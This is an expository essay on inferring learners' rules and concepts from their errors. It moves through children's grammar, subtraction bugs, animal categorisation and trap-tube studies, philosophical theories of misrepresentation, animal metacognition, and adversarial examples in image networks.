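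A child who says "broke" 39 times and "breaked" once would not count as having a faulty rule by the standard Brown and VanLehn set for subtraction. Her one error is still good evidence that she has learned the regular rule of adding "-ed", because a child who only copied adults would hardly ever say "breaked".

To explain the low rate, Marcus and colleagues propose that the child knows "broke" and that her memory of it normally blocks the regular rule. When she fails to retrieve "broke" in time, she adds the regular ending. This predicts that she will make fewer errors on verbs whose past tense she hears often, and the children did overregularise a verb less if their parents used its irregular form more. The errors also began at about the time the children started to reliably mark the past tense of regular verbs. On this account, "breaked" begins with a lapse of memory, but its form comes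 from a rule the child has learned.

The psychologist Michael Maratsos (2000) objected in *More Overregularizations After All* that an overall error rate can hide frequent errors on less common verbs. For example, a child might use very common verbs 190 times without a mistake and rarer ones ten times, overregularising five of the ten. Her overall error rate would be 2.5 per cent, but she would get the rarer verbs wrong half the time. It would then be harder to argue that she knows the irregular forms of those verbs well and has only failed to retrieve them. Researchers also dispute whether children's minds contain a rule at all, since neural networks with no separately stored rule can produce similar errors.

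### Predictions in advance and errors left over

Siegler's result is persuasive partly because he worked out what each rule would predict before he tested the children. A program that diagnoses subtraction bugs usually starts instead with the pupil's answers and searches for the bug, or combination of bugs, that reproduces them. Brown and VanLehn, in *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs*, describe the resulting catalogue as "ad hoc (by design!)", because they wanted a language flexible enough to describe whatever errors they found. This is useful for recording errors but does little to explain why pupils make these ones and not others.

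Repair theory was an attempt to derive the bugs from a few principles. The researchers began with the correct procedure, deleted one rule at a time, and applied every permitted repair wherever the incomplete procedure got stuck. This generated 33 procedures. When they first compared the list with their records in September 1979, 16 of the procedures were known bugs. By December they had found six more in pupils' work, although the paper elsewhere gives the new total as 21 rather than 22. Another ten had not yet appeared, and the researchers expected to find them eventually. A bug predicted before it is found in pupils' work is much better evidence than one that someone wrote down after seeing the pupil's answers.

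A theory could also score well by predicting nearly everything. To guard against this, Brown and VanLehn asked experts which procedures were so absurd that no pupil would follow them. Their theory generated one of these, in which the pupil borrows perfectly, even from zero, but works out only the units column. VanLehn later acknowledged that these judgements are less objective than a count of pupils' errors, but without them the researchers could not have penalised a theory for predicting too much.

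The theory missed far more bugs than it wrongly predicted. It accounted for only about a quarter of the 89 bugs researchers had recorded by then. Brown and VanLehn could raise the number it accounted for to 43 by adding nine further situations in which a pupil gets stuck, such as a column where the top digit is 1. They left this extension out of the theory because they had picked the nine situations to fit the bugs they already knew about.

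Siegler needed 30 problems for each child because his questions offered only three choices, whereas a short subtraction test with open answers can identify a bug. Children's speech isn't limited to fixed choices either, but nobody controls which verbs they use. A recording may contain "went" hundreds of times and the past tense of "break" only once or twice, too few to establish how often a particular child gets it wrong.

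In all three research programmes some errors fitted no rule, and some methods make these errors easier to see than others. Siegler could count the children who matched none of his four rules. DEBUGGY does not diagnose pupils who switch repairs during a test, so they can drop out of the results altogether, and researchers then have to search their answers for a pattern by hand. If a researcher describes only the pupils DEBUGGY could diagnose, faulty rules will look more common and more stable than they are.

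## What the errors of pigeons, rats and monkeys showed

A pupil can give any number as the answer to a subtraction problem, but a rat in a maze can usually only go left or right, so a single wrong turn reveals very little about what it has learned. Animal researchers therefore record long runs of choices. In the early 1930s, the psychologist Isadore Krechevsky used such runs to look for rules in rats' choices during the days before they solved a problem. Many psychologists had treated the choices from this period as noise.

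### Errors on the way to a solution

Krechevsky started from a remark by the psychologist Karl Lashley, who had trained several hundred rats on problems such as choosing a lit passage over a dark one. Lashley had the impression that the rats were following rules from early on. Before a rat began to respond to the light, it would usually keep to one side, alternate between sides, or choose according to the experimenter's movements. An ordinary learning curve does not show this, because if the lit passage is on the left half the time, a rat that always goes left will be correct on half its trials, just like a rat that chooses at random.

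Lashley regretted that he had no objective way to record such behaviour. Krechevsky tried to provide one in *On the Pre-Solution Period in Learning*, using rats that had to learn whether to take a passage with a hurdle in it. He scored the same choices against several possible rules. A rat making 40 left-or-right choices a day at random would go left at least 30 times on only about one day in 900, so a rat that did this for several days running would almost certainly prefer the left. But with eight such rules, each as hard to satisfy by chance, a rat choosing at random could appear to follow at least one of them on up to one day in 110.

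Krechevsky called these rules "hypotheses". He concluded that the rat is "attempting various solutions and giving them up when they fail" until it reaches the correct one. On this view, most of the rat's early errors are systematic and come from a rule, such as one about position, that it will later drop.

Different rats may also try different rules. Krechevsky (1933) tested two strains that another psychologist had bred to be good or bad at mazes, in an apparatus where a rat could adopt any of eight hypotheses. None of them solved the problem, so a rat's preferences did not reflect what the experimenter rewarded. According to Hamblin Smith's summary from the time, in *The Docile Nature of Hypotheses*, the "bright" rats seemed to prefer spatial hypotheses and the "dull" rats visual ones, while 20 unselected rats showed no preference. Krechevsky found no general difference in ability between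 the strains. A rat that looks for visual cues will do badly in a maze where only the turns matter, and its errors there may reflect the kind of rule it tries first rather than slow learning.

The psychologist Kenneth Spence rejected the idea that rats test hypotheses and offered another explanation for the same runs of errors. He proposed that finding food strengthens a rat's tendency to approach every feature of the passage it has just chosen, including its side and its brightness, and that finding no food weakens that tendency. A rat that always goes left finds food when the left passage is lit and none when it is dark. Every trial therefore adds a little to the attraction of light, but the rat's choices do not show this until light attracts it more strongly than the left side does.

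The two accounts make different predictions if the experimenter switches the reward to the dark passage while the rat is still going left every time. If the rat has been considering only position, the switch should not slow its learning. If it has also been learning about light, it must unlearn that and should take longer than a rat whose rewards stayed the same. Spence (1945) found this delay in *An Experimental Test of the Continuity and Non-Continuity Theories of Discrimination Learning*, although other experiments gave mixed results. The rats' errors correctly showed that position governed their choices, but not that the rats had also begun to learn the right rule.

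Harry Harlow (1950), in *Analysis of Discrimination Learning by Monkeys*, separated errors with different causes. His monkeys chose between two objects, one of which had food under it, and the objects changed sides unpredictably from trial to trial. After a few trials the monkeys moved on to a new pair. Harlow distinguished four tendencies that produce errors, which he called error factors:

| Error factor | What the monkey does |
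|---|---|
| Stimulus perseveration | Keeps choosing the same object although it never has food under it |
| Position habit | Keeps choosing the same side |
| Differential cue | Finds food under an object on the left, and goes wrong when that object moves to the right |
| Response shift | Finds food under one object, then tries the other |

The third factor arises because the first reward is ambiguous. A monkey that finds a raisin under a funnel on the left can't yet tell whether the funnel or the left side matters. An experimenter can estimate how many errors this ambiguity causes by comparing trials on which the funnel has stayed in place with trials on which it has just moved. If a monkey errs on 10 per cent of trials when the funnel stays and 30 per cent when it moves, the extra 20 percentage points are probably due to confusion about place. Response shifts need a different explanation,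 since a monkey may know where the food was and still want to see what is under the other object.

Harlow argued that much of what monkeys learn over many such problems is to stop making these errors. After a few hundred pairs, they chose correctly almost every time from the second trial on, even with objects they had never seen before. They still made errors on the first trial of each problem, but they could only guess on that trial, so those errors revealed nothing about what they had learned. Their success from the second trial on suggests that they had learned a rule that applies to any pair of objects: stay with an object that had food under it, and switch if it had none.

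### Trees, celery and a vine on a wall

Harlow's monkeys saw the same two objects again on the next trial, but Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland had pigeons sort photographs in which the target looked different each time. In their 1964 study, which *Mechanisms of object recognition* identifies as the first published work of this kind, pigeons could earn food by pecking a key when a photograph included people, but not when it didn't. The experimenters measured how much the birds pecked at each picture, so an error, such as pecking at an empty street, could be large or small.

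In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (1976), Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable tested pigeons on three categories: trees, water and one particular person. Some pictures were deliberately hard, showing only part of a tree or trees in the distance. Others had no tree but showed something similar, such as celery or a vine climbing a wall. The pigeons pecked differently at pictures with and without trees, and did nearly as well with new pictures as with those they had trained on.

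This rules out rote memory as a full explanation, and the near misses make some simple rules less plausible. A pigeon that pecked at anything green should peck at the celery. An average over many pictures could hide this error, since a pigeon that got only the celery and the vine wrong in a set of 80 would still be correct on 78, or 97.5 per cent. A pigeon's responses to those two pictures are therefore better evidence of whether it pecks at anything green than its overall score.

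Herrnstein and his colleagues argued that no simple list of common visual elements identifies all the pictures with trees. They suggested that the pictures have what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance, in which members of a group share overlapping features but no feature is common to all. They also thought pigeons are innately disposed to form the category of trees from examples.

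However, a pigeon could sort by family resemblance using appearance alone. Suppose a bird gives a picture one point each for green, bark, branches and a broad crown, and pecks if the total is at least three. A leafless oak gets three points for its bark, branches and crown, and a palm gets three for its green, bark and crown. Celery might get only two, for green and for stalks that look like branches, and so might the vine. This bird would pass the near-miss test without depending on any one feature, but it would know only how trees look.

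Allen and Hauser make a similar objection, noting that "concept" appears in the paper's title but almost nowhere else. The text uses "category" instead, which can mean just the groups into which people sort the pictures. Many other researchers nevertheless cited the study as proof that pigeons have concepts such as *tree*. The pigeons' transfer to new pictures does support a concept of some kind, but it could have been only the concept of a certain look, as with the person who sorts distributors by shape.

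Any innate disposition would also have to be fairly general. Herrnstein and de Villiers (1980) reported in *Fish as a Natural Category for People and Pigeons* that pigeons could learn to sort underwater photographs by whether they contained fish, which pigeons have no obvious need to recognise.

### The capuchins and the colour red

D'Amato and Van Sant used a similar task with their seven capuchins and analysed the mistakes of monkeys that had already passed the transfer test. They scored a monkey's response the first time it saw each new slide, before it could learn from the reward for that slide. This first-trial transfer became significant after the monkeys had seen between 20 and 100 examples. Three of the seven then sorted a different collection of slides and again did well, so their success did not depend on some peculiarity of the first collection, such as where the photographer had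 taken the pictures.

The errors suggested a simpler explanation, and later reviewers cite the study as a case in which the monkeys sorted the slides by a single feature, the colour red. The monkeys classed some pictures that had a reddish patch but no people as pictures of people. Later writers retell the examples of a slice of watermelon and a dead flamingo in a predator's mouth. Many photographs of people also contain reddish patches, such as skin and clothes, so a monkey that looked for them would usually be right.

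An invented set of 100 slides illustrates how well such a monkey could do, and what we could not tell from its errors. Fifty of the slides show people, and 42 of these include a red patch. Six of the other fifty slides also include one. The table gives the number of slides of each kind that three imaginary monkeys would sort as people.

| Kind of slide | Number of slides | Monkey that goes only by red | Monkey that recognises people | Monkey that recognises people and also accepts red |
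|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, red patch | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Person, no red patch | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| No person, red patch | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| No person, no red patch | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correct answers** | 100 | 86 | 100 | 94 |

The monkey that goes only by red gets 86 per cent right, and would do equally well on any other collection in which red patches were as common. Good results on a second collection are therefore weak evidence that a monkey is not following this rule.

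The first and third monkeys both mistake the watermelon for a person. The first has no concept of a person, only a concept of redness that happens to work. The third has a concept of a person but also uses redness as a shortcut. An experimenter can't tell them apart by their errors on red things, but can by showing them slides of people without any red, which only the first monkey rejects. An experimenter who counted only false alarms might conclude that a monkey lacked the concept when it had the concept but also accepted red things.

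Red may also be part of how a monkey recognises people, not just a cue it uses instead of recognising them. Orangutans that had learned to sort photographs of apes and other primates did worse when experimenters altered the eyes in the pictures, and worst when the colours were changed. Both features help to define what the orangutans were sorting, so an animal that relies on them may still have a concept. An earlier analysis looked only at which unaltered pictures the orangutans got wrong. Those mistakes did not seem to be cases of mistaken identity, and some pictures may have distracted the orangutans because the animal in them had an unusual colour or shape. The two methods pointed to somewhat different features, so when an error suggests that an animal relies on a feature, it is worth changing that feature and testing again.

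According to Allen and Hauser, D'Amato and Van Sant claimed to have evidence that the monkeys represented the concept of a person, but admitted that they had not distinguished this from stimulus generalisation, which is responding to a new thing because it resembles an old one. They doubted that more experiments of the same kind would help, partly because psychologists did not agree on what a concept is.

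Other researchers have given more weight to the transfer than to the errors. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* cites the study as showing that monkeys can generalise to new pictures of people if the training set is large enough. It adds that members of such a category look so alike that an animal may be able to sort them without being capable of abstraction.

### The trap tube turned over

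In another well-known study of capuchins, *Tool Use in Capuchin Monkeys*, Visalberghi and Trinca (1989) gave four monkeys a horizontal transparent tube with food inside and sticks to push it out. Three of them began using the sticks without training. When the task was made harder, so that the monkeys had to combine or modify the sticks first, they always got the food in the end but kept making errors despite practice. Visalberghi and Trinca took this as evidence that a monkey can succeed at a task without understanding it.

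Visalberghi and Limongelli put a small trap beneath a hole in the middle of the tube (*Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, 1994). The food lay to one side of the trap, so a monkey that put the stick in at the wrong end pushed the food into the trap and lost it. Four capuchins had 140 trials each. Three never did better than chance, and the fourth learned to get the food out.

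She may have understood that food falls into holes, or she may have learned to put the stick in at the end farther from the food. If the food is just left of a central trap, the right-hand end is farther away, and a stick from that side pushes the food left, away from the trap. This rule works on every trial as long as the trap is in the middle.

The experimenters then turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could not catch anything. The monkey could now use either end, but she kept choosing the farther one. Visalberghi and Limongelli concluded that she had been following a rule about distance and did not understand what the trap did. Daniel Povinelli reached a similar conclusion in *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000) about a chimpanzee, the only one of his animals that learned to avoid the trap. The chimpanzee kept avoiding the trap when it was harmless.

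Neither animal made an error with the tube turned over, because both ends now worked. An animal that understood the trap could still keep to a habit that had always worked and now did no harm. In 2005, Silva, Page and Silva showed in *Methodological–conceptual problems in the study of chimpanzees' folk physics* that people do something similar. Adults given trap-tube problems preferred to insert the stick at the end farther from the reward even when they did not need to. In a related task, in which a hole in a table can catch the reward, adults avoided the side with the hole even when it could not trap anything, though few psychologists would conclude from this that they do not understand holes.

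The strength of the original evidence depends on how often an animal that understands the trap would still choose the far end of the overturned tube. Suppose an animal that follows the distance rule chooses the far end with probability 0.95. If an animal that understands the trap would choose either end equally often, ten far-end choices in a row are about 600 times as likely from the rule follower. If habit would lead the animal that understands the trap to choose the far end with probability 0.9, the same ten choices are less than twice as likely from the rule follower. The experiments with people are a reason to doubt that an animal that understands the trap would choose both ends equally often, but they do not establish the right probability for capuchins.

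An animal that stops avoiding a trap once it is harmless provides stronger evidence, because an animal following a fixed rule would keep avoiding it. In 2006 Mulcahy and Call tested ten apes, including five orangutans, with a tube that allowed them to rake the food towards themselves as well as push it away. When the experimenters turned the tube over, the apes stopped avoiding the trap, which is evidence against a rule followed regardless of where the trap is. They may have understood that the trap was now harmless, or they may have treated the overturned tube as a new problem and chosen an end without considering the trap.

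A better test is to change the tube so that an animal following the distance rule loses the food. Suppose a tube is 60 cm long, with a working trap 20 cm from the left end and the food 25 cm from the same end. An animal that follows the distance rule will insert the stick from the right, the end farther from the food, and push the food into the trap. One that understands the trap will insert it from the left. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) ruled out the distance rule for the two of their five chimpanzees that had learned to avoid the trap. They favoured the explanation that both understood how the stick's movement affected the food.

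But the chimpanzees could have followed a different rule, such as always pushing the food away from the hole. This rule succeeds wherever the trap is, as long as the trap works. It would fail on some of the tubes Seed's group built for the rooks, which had a decoy as well as a trap. Poor performance on the trap tube can also lead researchers to underestimate what an animal knows, since *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool Use* (2009) found that having to use a tool profoundly affected whether chimpanzees could solve the problem.

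The capuchin may therefore have been following a rule about distance when the tube was overturned, or it may have understood the trap and also had a harmless habit. The results from the three monkeys that failed are less ambiguous, because after 140 trials each they had not learned even the distance rule, but the results don't show why.

### Which features control the sorting

Since the 1980s, experimenters have increasingly altered pictures one feature at a time instead of waiting for a revealing mistake. Sometimes a single feature controls the response, as with pigeons that had learned to sort pictures of birds and mammals and went by the direction of the body's long axis. More often an animal does worse when experimenters remove one feature, but still does better than chance, which suggests that it uses several. Chimpanzees trained on colour photographs did not spontaneously extend their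 sorting to black-and-white line drawings, which people find easy to recognise.

Some of this work suggests that pigeons rely more on local details and primates more on the overall appearance of a picture. But experimenters have often given different species different pictures and training, which may explain some of the contrast. One research group gave rhesus monkeys and orangutans the same pictures of birds, fish, flowers and people, then removed the colour, reduced the pictures to line drawings or scrambled them. Both species used local details and overall appearance in much the same way.

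*Mechanisms of object recognition* argues that the same kind of shape processing used in models of primate vision can explain much of what is known about how pigeons perceive objects. But pigeons and primates seem to differ in how readily they adopt a simple rule. In experiments with artificial patterns, people, macaques and capuchins learn faster when they can sort by one dimension than when they have to combine dimensions. Pigeons learn both kinds of task equally quickly. A capuchin might therefore be more likely than a pigeon to settle on one feature, such as red, although those experiments did not test this with photographs.

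Experimenters can also make a task harder to solve with a single cue. Altschul, Jensen and Terrace (2017), in *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques*, showed seven macaques and 41 people four pictures at a time, each from a different category, and trained them to respond to the categories in a fixed order. The pictures were drawn at random from large collections, so they changed on every trial. A learner that guesses without choosing any picture twice has only a 1 in 24 chance of getting the whole order right, compared with 1 in 2 when it chooses between two categories. Its errors are also more informative, because they show which categories it confused. A monkey that relied only on red might pick out the picture of a person, but it would still need other features to put the other three in order.

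A much larger experiment tested which rules monkeys can generalise. Zhang, Okazawa and colleagues gave three macaques more than ten sorting tasks over about 315,000 trials (Wang, 2026, *How monkeys carve up the visual world*). The monkeys learned common distinctions, such as animate and inanimate, within two or three days and then applied them to new pictures, including pictures of kinds of object that had not appeared in training. Control tests indicated that they were not memorising the pictures or relying on a single cue such as colour or fur texture.

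When the experimenters divided the pictures into two groups at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and generalised poorly. A random division has no rule to find, so a monkey can learn it only picture by picture. The monkeys did generalise the distinctions between indoor and outdoor scenes and between large and small objects, but not the distinction between Eastern and Western cultural objects, which people generalise well. Wang sees this as a hint of "where vision ends and cultural knowledge begins". The failure suggests that the monkeys lacked a usable concept of the distinction. To identify the rule they were following instead, an experimenter would need to know which Eastern objects they sorted as Western, and whether these shared a visible feature.

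The monkeys that distinguished animate from inanimate things may have some idea of what it means to be alive, or they may have learned how living things tend to look. Wang leaves this question open. If a monkey sorted a picture of a realistic toy dog with the animals, that would not settle it, because a good replica can also fool a learner that has the concept of being alive.

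## By whose standard a response is an error

D'Amato and Van Sant counted it as an error when a capuchin classed a slice of watermelon as a person, and it was an error by the standard of our concept of a person. But if the monkey was sorting slides by whether they had a red patch, it applied its own concept correctly and would have made an error only by rejecting the watermelon. Similarly, a pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column follows her rule correctly when she answers 26 to 52 − 38.

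Much of the reasoning about errors does not depend on whose standard is used. A teacher can describe 26 as "an answer other than 14", and it is still 90 times as likely from a pupil with the faulty rule as from one who guesses. The standard matters when a researcher wants to say that a learner has a concept and has misapplied it. The imaginary monkey that recognises people and also accepts red things may have the concept of a person and be mistaken about watermelons, or it may have a single odd concept, *person or red thing*, and not be mistaken. Both descriptions predict the same response to every slide, so an experimenter could not choose between them by showing it more slides.

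### Horses, and cows on dark nights

Philosophers ran into this problem when they tried to explain how a brain state can be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories that start from the idea that a state means *horse* because horses cause it. In an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a cow on a dark night sometimes causes the same state. The person seems to have mistaken a cow for a horse, but if a state means whatever causes it, this one means *horse or cow on a dark night*, and the person is right about the cow. We could redescribe any mistake in this way, as the correct use of a broader concept. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because the broader concept joins the two causes with "or".

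Fred Dretske, another philosopher, proposed that a state gets its meaning during a period of learning. A teacher shows the learner horses in good light until the state responds to them. From then on it means *horse*, and if a cow sets it off, the learner has made a mistake. Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning stops. He also argued that if the learner had met a cow on a dark night just before her training ended, it would have set off the same state, so we could equally well say that she had learned to recognise anything that was either a horse or a cow on a dark night. Dretske can't reply that the teacher meant her to learn *horse*, because a theory that is supposed to explain how thoughts can be about horses can't take the teacher's thoughts about horses for granted.

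Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that Dretske has to choose between a definite meaning and a realistic account of mistakes. Suppose that a state in a bird's brain makes it snap at things, and that while the bird is learning, the state occurs 80 times for houseflies, 15 times for other flies and 5 times for specks of ash. If the state has to mean something that was there every time, it means *small dark moving speck*, and the bird made no mistakes while it was learning. If 95 times out of 100 is enough, the state could mean *fly*, which would make the responses to ash mistakes. If 80 is enough, it could also mean *housefly*, which would make the responses to other flies mistakes too. The number of mistakes in the same record therefore depends on where we set the threshold.

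Fodor's own solution was that some causes depend on others. Cows on dark nights set off the state only because horses do. If horses stopped setting it off, cows would stop too, but if cows stopped, horses could go on doing so. The state therefore means *horse*. By the same test, the state of the capuchin that goes only by red means *red*, because people set it off only by having red patches, so the capuchin was right about the watermelon. But for the monkey that accepts people and also accepts red things, neither cause depends on the other, and Fodor's test gives no reason to call the watermelon a mistake.

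Critics have also pointed out that a drug or an electrode could trigger almost any brain state, whether or not horses do. It is hard to see why cows should trigger the state only because horses do, unless the state already means *horse* and the person mistakes cows for horses, which is what the theory was meant to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the causes that fix a state's meaning from the rest.

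Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle about rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now answers 125 to 68 + 57. A sceptic tells her that this is a mistake, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both rules. She can't refute him by saying that she is inclined to answer 125, because people are also inclined to make mistakes. If she regularly forgot to carry, we would not conclude that by "plus" she meant a rule that made those answers correct. The many-to-one problem is about what an outside observer can find out, whereas Kripke's sceptic claims that even complete knowledge of the woman's past, including everything that went on in her mind, would not establish which rule she meant or, therefore,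 which answer is the mistake.

### Learners that correct themselves

Colin Allen, who with Hauser distinguished recognising an X from recognising something as an X, later suggested a way to find out whether an animal has a standard of its own. Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, proposes looking for evidence that an animal monitors its own errors. He sets three conditions for reasonably attributing the concept *tree* to it:

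1. It systematically tells some trees from some things that are not trees.
2. It can detect some of its own errors in doing so.
3. It can learn to do better as a result of detecting them.

The pigeons that sorted photographs of trees met the first condition. To meet the second, a pigeon that had pecked at the celery would have to detect that its response was wrong. Allen argues that it could do this only by comparing the response with an internal representation that doesn't depend on what it is currently perceiving, and that we can reasonably call this representation a concept. If the pigeon corrects itself about the celery, it was not using the concept *tree or celery*.

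The source of the correction matters. A pigeon that stops pecking at celery because celery never brings food may have learned only what the experimenter rewards. An image network trained on labels that people supply is in a similar position. Buckner excludes such training from his theory because the person who supplies the labels has already decided what counts as an error. He requires the learner to detect its own errors by predicting what it will perceive next and checking the prediction.

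Buckner's example is a plastic decoy duck. An animal that takes it for a duck will expect it to quack and to have feathers. When it does neither, the animal has evidence that it was wrong, and may give more weight to quacking and less to shape in future. Buckner proposes that a representation means whatever this kind of correction would tend to make it track better. The animal's representation means *duck* even while decoys still fool it, because correction tends to make it respond to ducks and not to decoys. On this view, we can count taking the decoy for a duck as a mistake without appealing to a teacher or to the animal's past.

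Applied to the capuchins, the proposal implies that a slide experiment can reveal little about the animals' own concepts. A monkey that takes a real watermelon for a person can check by waiting to see whether it moves, or by going up to smell it. With a slide of a watermelon, the only sign of a mistake is that no food follows. If food is all the monkey can check, its corrections may lead it towards the concept *slide followed by food*, whatever concept it uses outside the laboratory.

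In *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, Parellada (2021) argues that vervet monkeys meet Allen's conditions. Vervets give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Young ones sometimes give the wrong call, or give an alarm when there is no predator, and they improve over time. This evidence is limited, because a young vervet could improve without ever detecting an error of its own. It could have seen more eagles, or older monkeys could react differently to right and wrong calls. Parellada also notes that Allen said researchers had not thoroughly investigated the second and third conditions.

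### Davidson's demand for language

The philosopher Donald Davidson would not have accepted self-correction as enough. He agreed that animals tell things apart and learn from their mistakes, but he held that to believe something, a creature must understand that its belief could be false. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and am surprised to find none, I realise that my belief was false, so I must have the idea of facts that do not depend on what I believe. Davidson thought only a creature with language could have this idea. A dog that barks up a tree after the cat has gone may change its behaviour when it finds no cat, but on his view it has not discovered that it was wrong.

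A learner can stop doing something that fails without thinking about truth, so Davidson is right that these are different abilities. The dispute is over whether a standard of error requires thinking about truth. Allen's conditions require only an internal standard with which the animal can compare its responses. Davidson's requirement is also hard to apply consistently because, as Parellada points out, it would seem to imply, implausibly, that people with impaired language lack beliefs and concepts.

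Parellada also disputes Allen's view that his criterion is empirical. Allen compared his three conditions to a victim's blood on a pair of socks, which is good evidence that the owner is a murderer but no part of what it means to be one. Parellada replies that we can tell what counts as evidence of murder because we already know what murder is. We have no such independent grasp of what an animal's concept is, and Allen's conditions help to decide what we will call one. Experiments can establish whether a vervet detects its errors, but not that a vervet that does so has a concept, because that claim is a proposal about how to use the word.

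This objection limits what Allen can claim, but his conditions are still useful. He and Davidson could agree on every fact about the vervets and still disagree about whether vervets have concepts. But a researcher who wants to know whether a monkey treats the watermelon as a mistake needs only the facts about how the monkey corrects itself.

### Rats that decline a test

Experiments on whether animals know when they are likely to be wrong come closest to testing Allen's second condition. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, reviews several, including one he published with Allison Foote in 2007. A rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long by pressing one of two levers. The correct lever brought six food pellets and the wrong one none. On some trials, before the levers appeared, the rat could put its nose into one opening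 in the wall to take the test or into another to skip it and get three pellets. On the other trials, it had to take the test.

The rats skipped the test more often when the noise was close to the boundary between short and long, where it was hardest to classify. They also did worse on hard noises when they had to take the test than when they had chosen to. We would expect both results if a rat can tell when it is unsure, because it could then skip the test on those trials unless it was forced to answer. A 2001 experiment had found the same two results in monkeys that could decline a test of their memory for a picture.

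But a simple model produces both results without assuming that the rat knows when it is uncertain. In this model, each possible response has a strength, and the rat makes the strongest one. "Short" is strongest for the shortest noises and weakens as they get longer, and "long" does the reverse. Skipping has the same modest strength on every trial, because it always brings three pellets. The table gives invented strengths for three noises.

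| How long the noise seems to the rat | Strength of "short" | Strength of "long" | Strength of skipping | What the rat does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Answers "short" |
| In the middle | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Skips |
| Very long | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Answers "long" |

This rat skips the hard noises because both answers are weak. The model can also explain why accuracy differs between free and forced trials. The same noise will seem slightly longer on some trials than on others. When it seems to be in the middle, the rat is more likely to get it wrong, and it skips those trials if it can. If it has to take the test, those trials lower its accuracy.

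J. David Smith and his colleagues published this model in 2008, and Crystal concluded that it undermined the evidence from his own rats. The model also fits the monkeys' results. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues likewise acknowledge that associative mechanisms could make animals appear to monitor their uncertainty in some of these experiments. Smith and some of his colleagues have since looked for flaws in specific associative explanations. Crystal thinks this misses the point, because such models are meant to show that an animal could produce the results without knowing anything about its own mind. He would like researchers to build an equally explicit model of an animal that knows when it is unsure, and then look for a procedure for which the two models predict different results.

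Even if the rats did know when they were unsure, the experiment would answer only part of the question about standards. The rat skips the test before answering, so at most it anticipates an error rather than noticing one it has made. The experimenters also decided which noises were short. To come closer to Allen's conditions, they could let the rat answer and then let it switch levers before it learns whether food is coming. If it switched mostly from wrong to right, it would be detecting some of its own errors, although the experimenters would still have to rule out a model like Smith's.

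### A panda that a network labels a gibbon

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered or chosen to make a system answer wrongly. In the best-known case, an image network labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. After researchers changed the pixels by amounts too small for people to see, it labelled the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Many researchers took such results as proof that networks lack the concepts their ordinary accuracy suggests they have.

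Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the altered pixels carry useful information. They started with small photographs in ten categories, such as dogs, cats and ships. They altered each photograph until a trained network assigned it to another category, chosen at random, and then labelled it with that category. A photograph that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with ordinary labels. It got 63.3 per cent right, where guessing would give 10 per cent.

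In a harder version, each category had one fixed wrong label, so all the dogs, for example, were labelled "frog". A network that learned from the visible animal would call an ordinary dog a frog and get almost everything wrong. The new network got 43.7 per cent right. It must have learned from patterns that people do not notice, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs, where they help to predict the correct label. This evidence suggests that the network that labelled the panda a gibbon was using a rule that generally works. The same is true of the capuchin if it was responding to red.

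Later work has limited this conclusion. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned almost nothing useful about ordinary pictures, so some adversarial examples are just faults in a particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the patterns are of little use to systems trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of an image. The patterns may therefore be useful mainly to networks that learn by predicting labels.

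Cameron Buckner had suggested a possibility of this kind in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020). A pattern can predict the label and still be an artefact, a product of how the network processes pictures. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, is a good sign that the sun was in front of the camera, but there was no ring of light in the scene. Someone who knows how lenses work can use the flare as evidence, while someone who doesn't may take it for an object. Buckner argues that we don't yet understand networks well enough to say which of their patterns are artefacts, so we can't tell whether a network that relies on these patterns has discovered something about pandas or only about its own processing.

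People may also see more in these pictures than researchers had assumed. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, showed people pictures that seemed meaningless but that networks confidently labelled as familiar objects. When asked to pick from a list the label the machine had chosen, participants were often right. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, points out that the two tasks differ. A person can say that a pattern of stripes looks like a school bus but isn't one. A network that must choose from a fixed set of labels cannot make that distinction, so its answer may be a reasonable judgement of what the picture looks like. If we mark it wrong because the picture doesn't show that object, we are treating it as an answer to a different question.

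How much people and networks agree about these pictures depends heavily on which pictures they see. In *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and ran five new experiments. They found much weaker agreement than Zhou and Firestone had, and none for pictures made by some well-known methods. But in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found some agreement even for very small changes. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People tended to pick the version altered to make a network answer "cat", although neither looked much like one.

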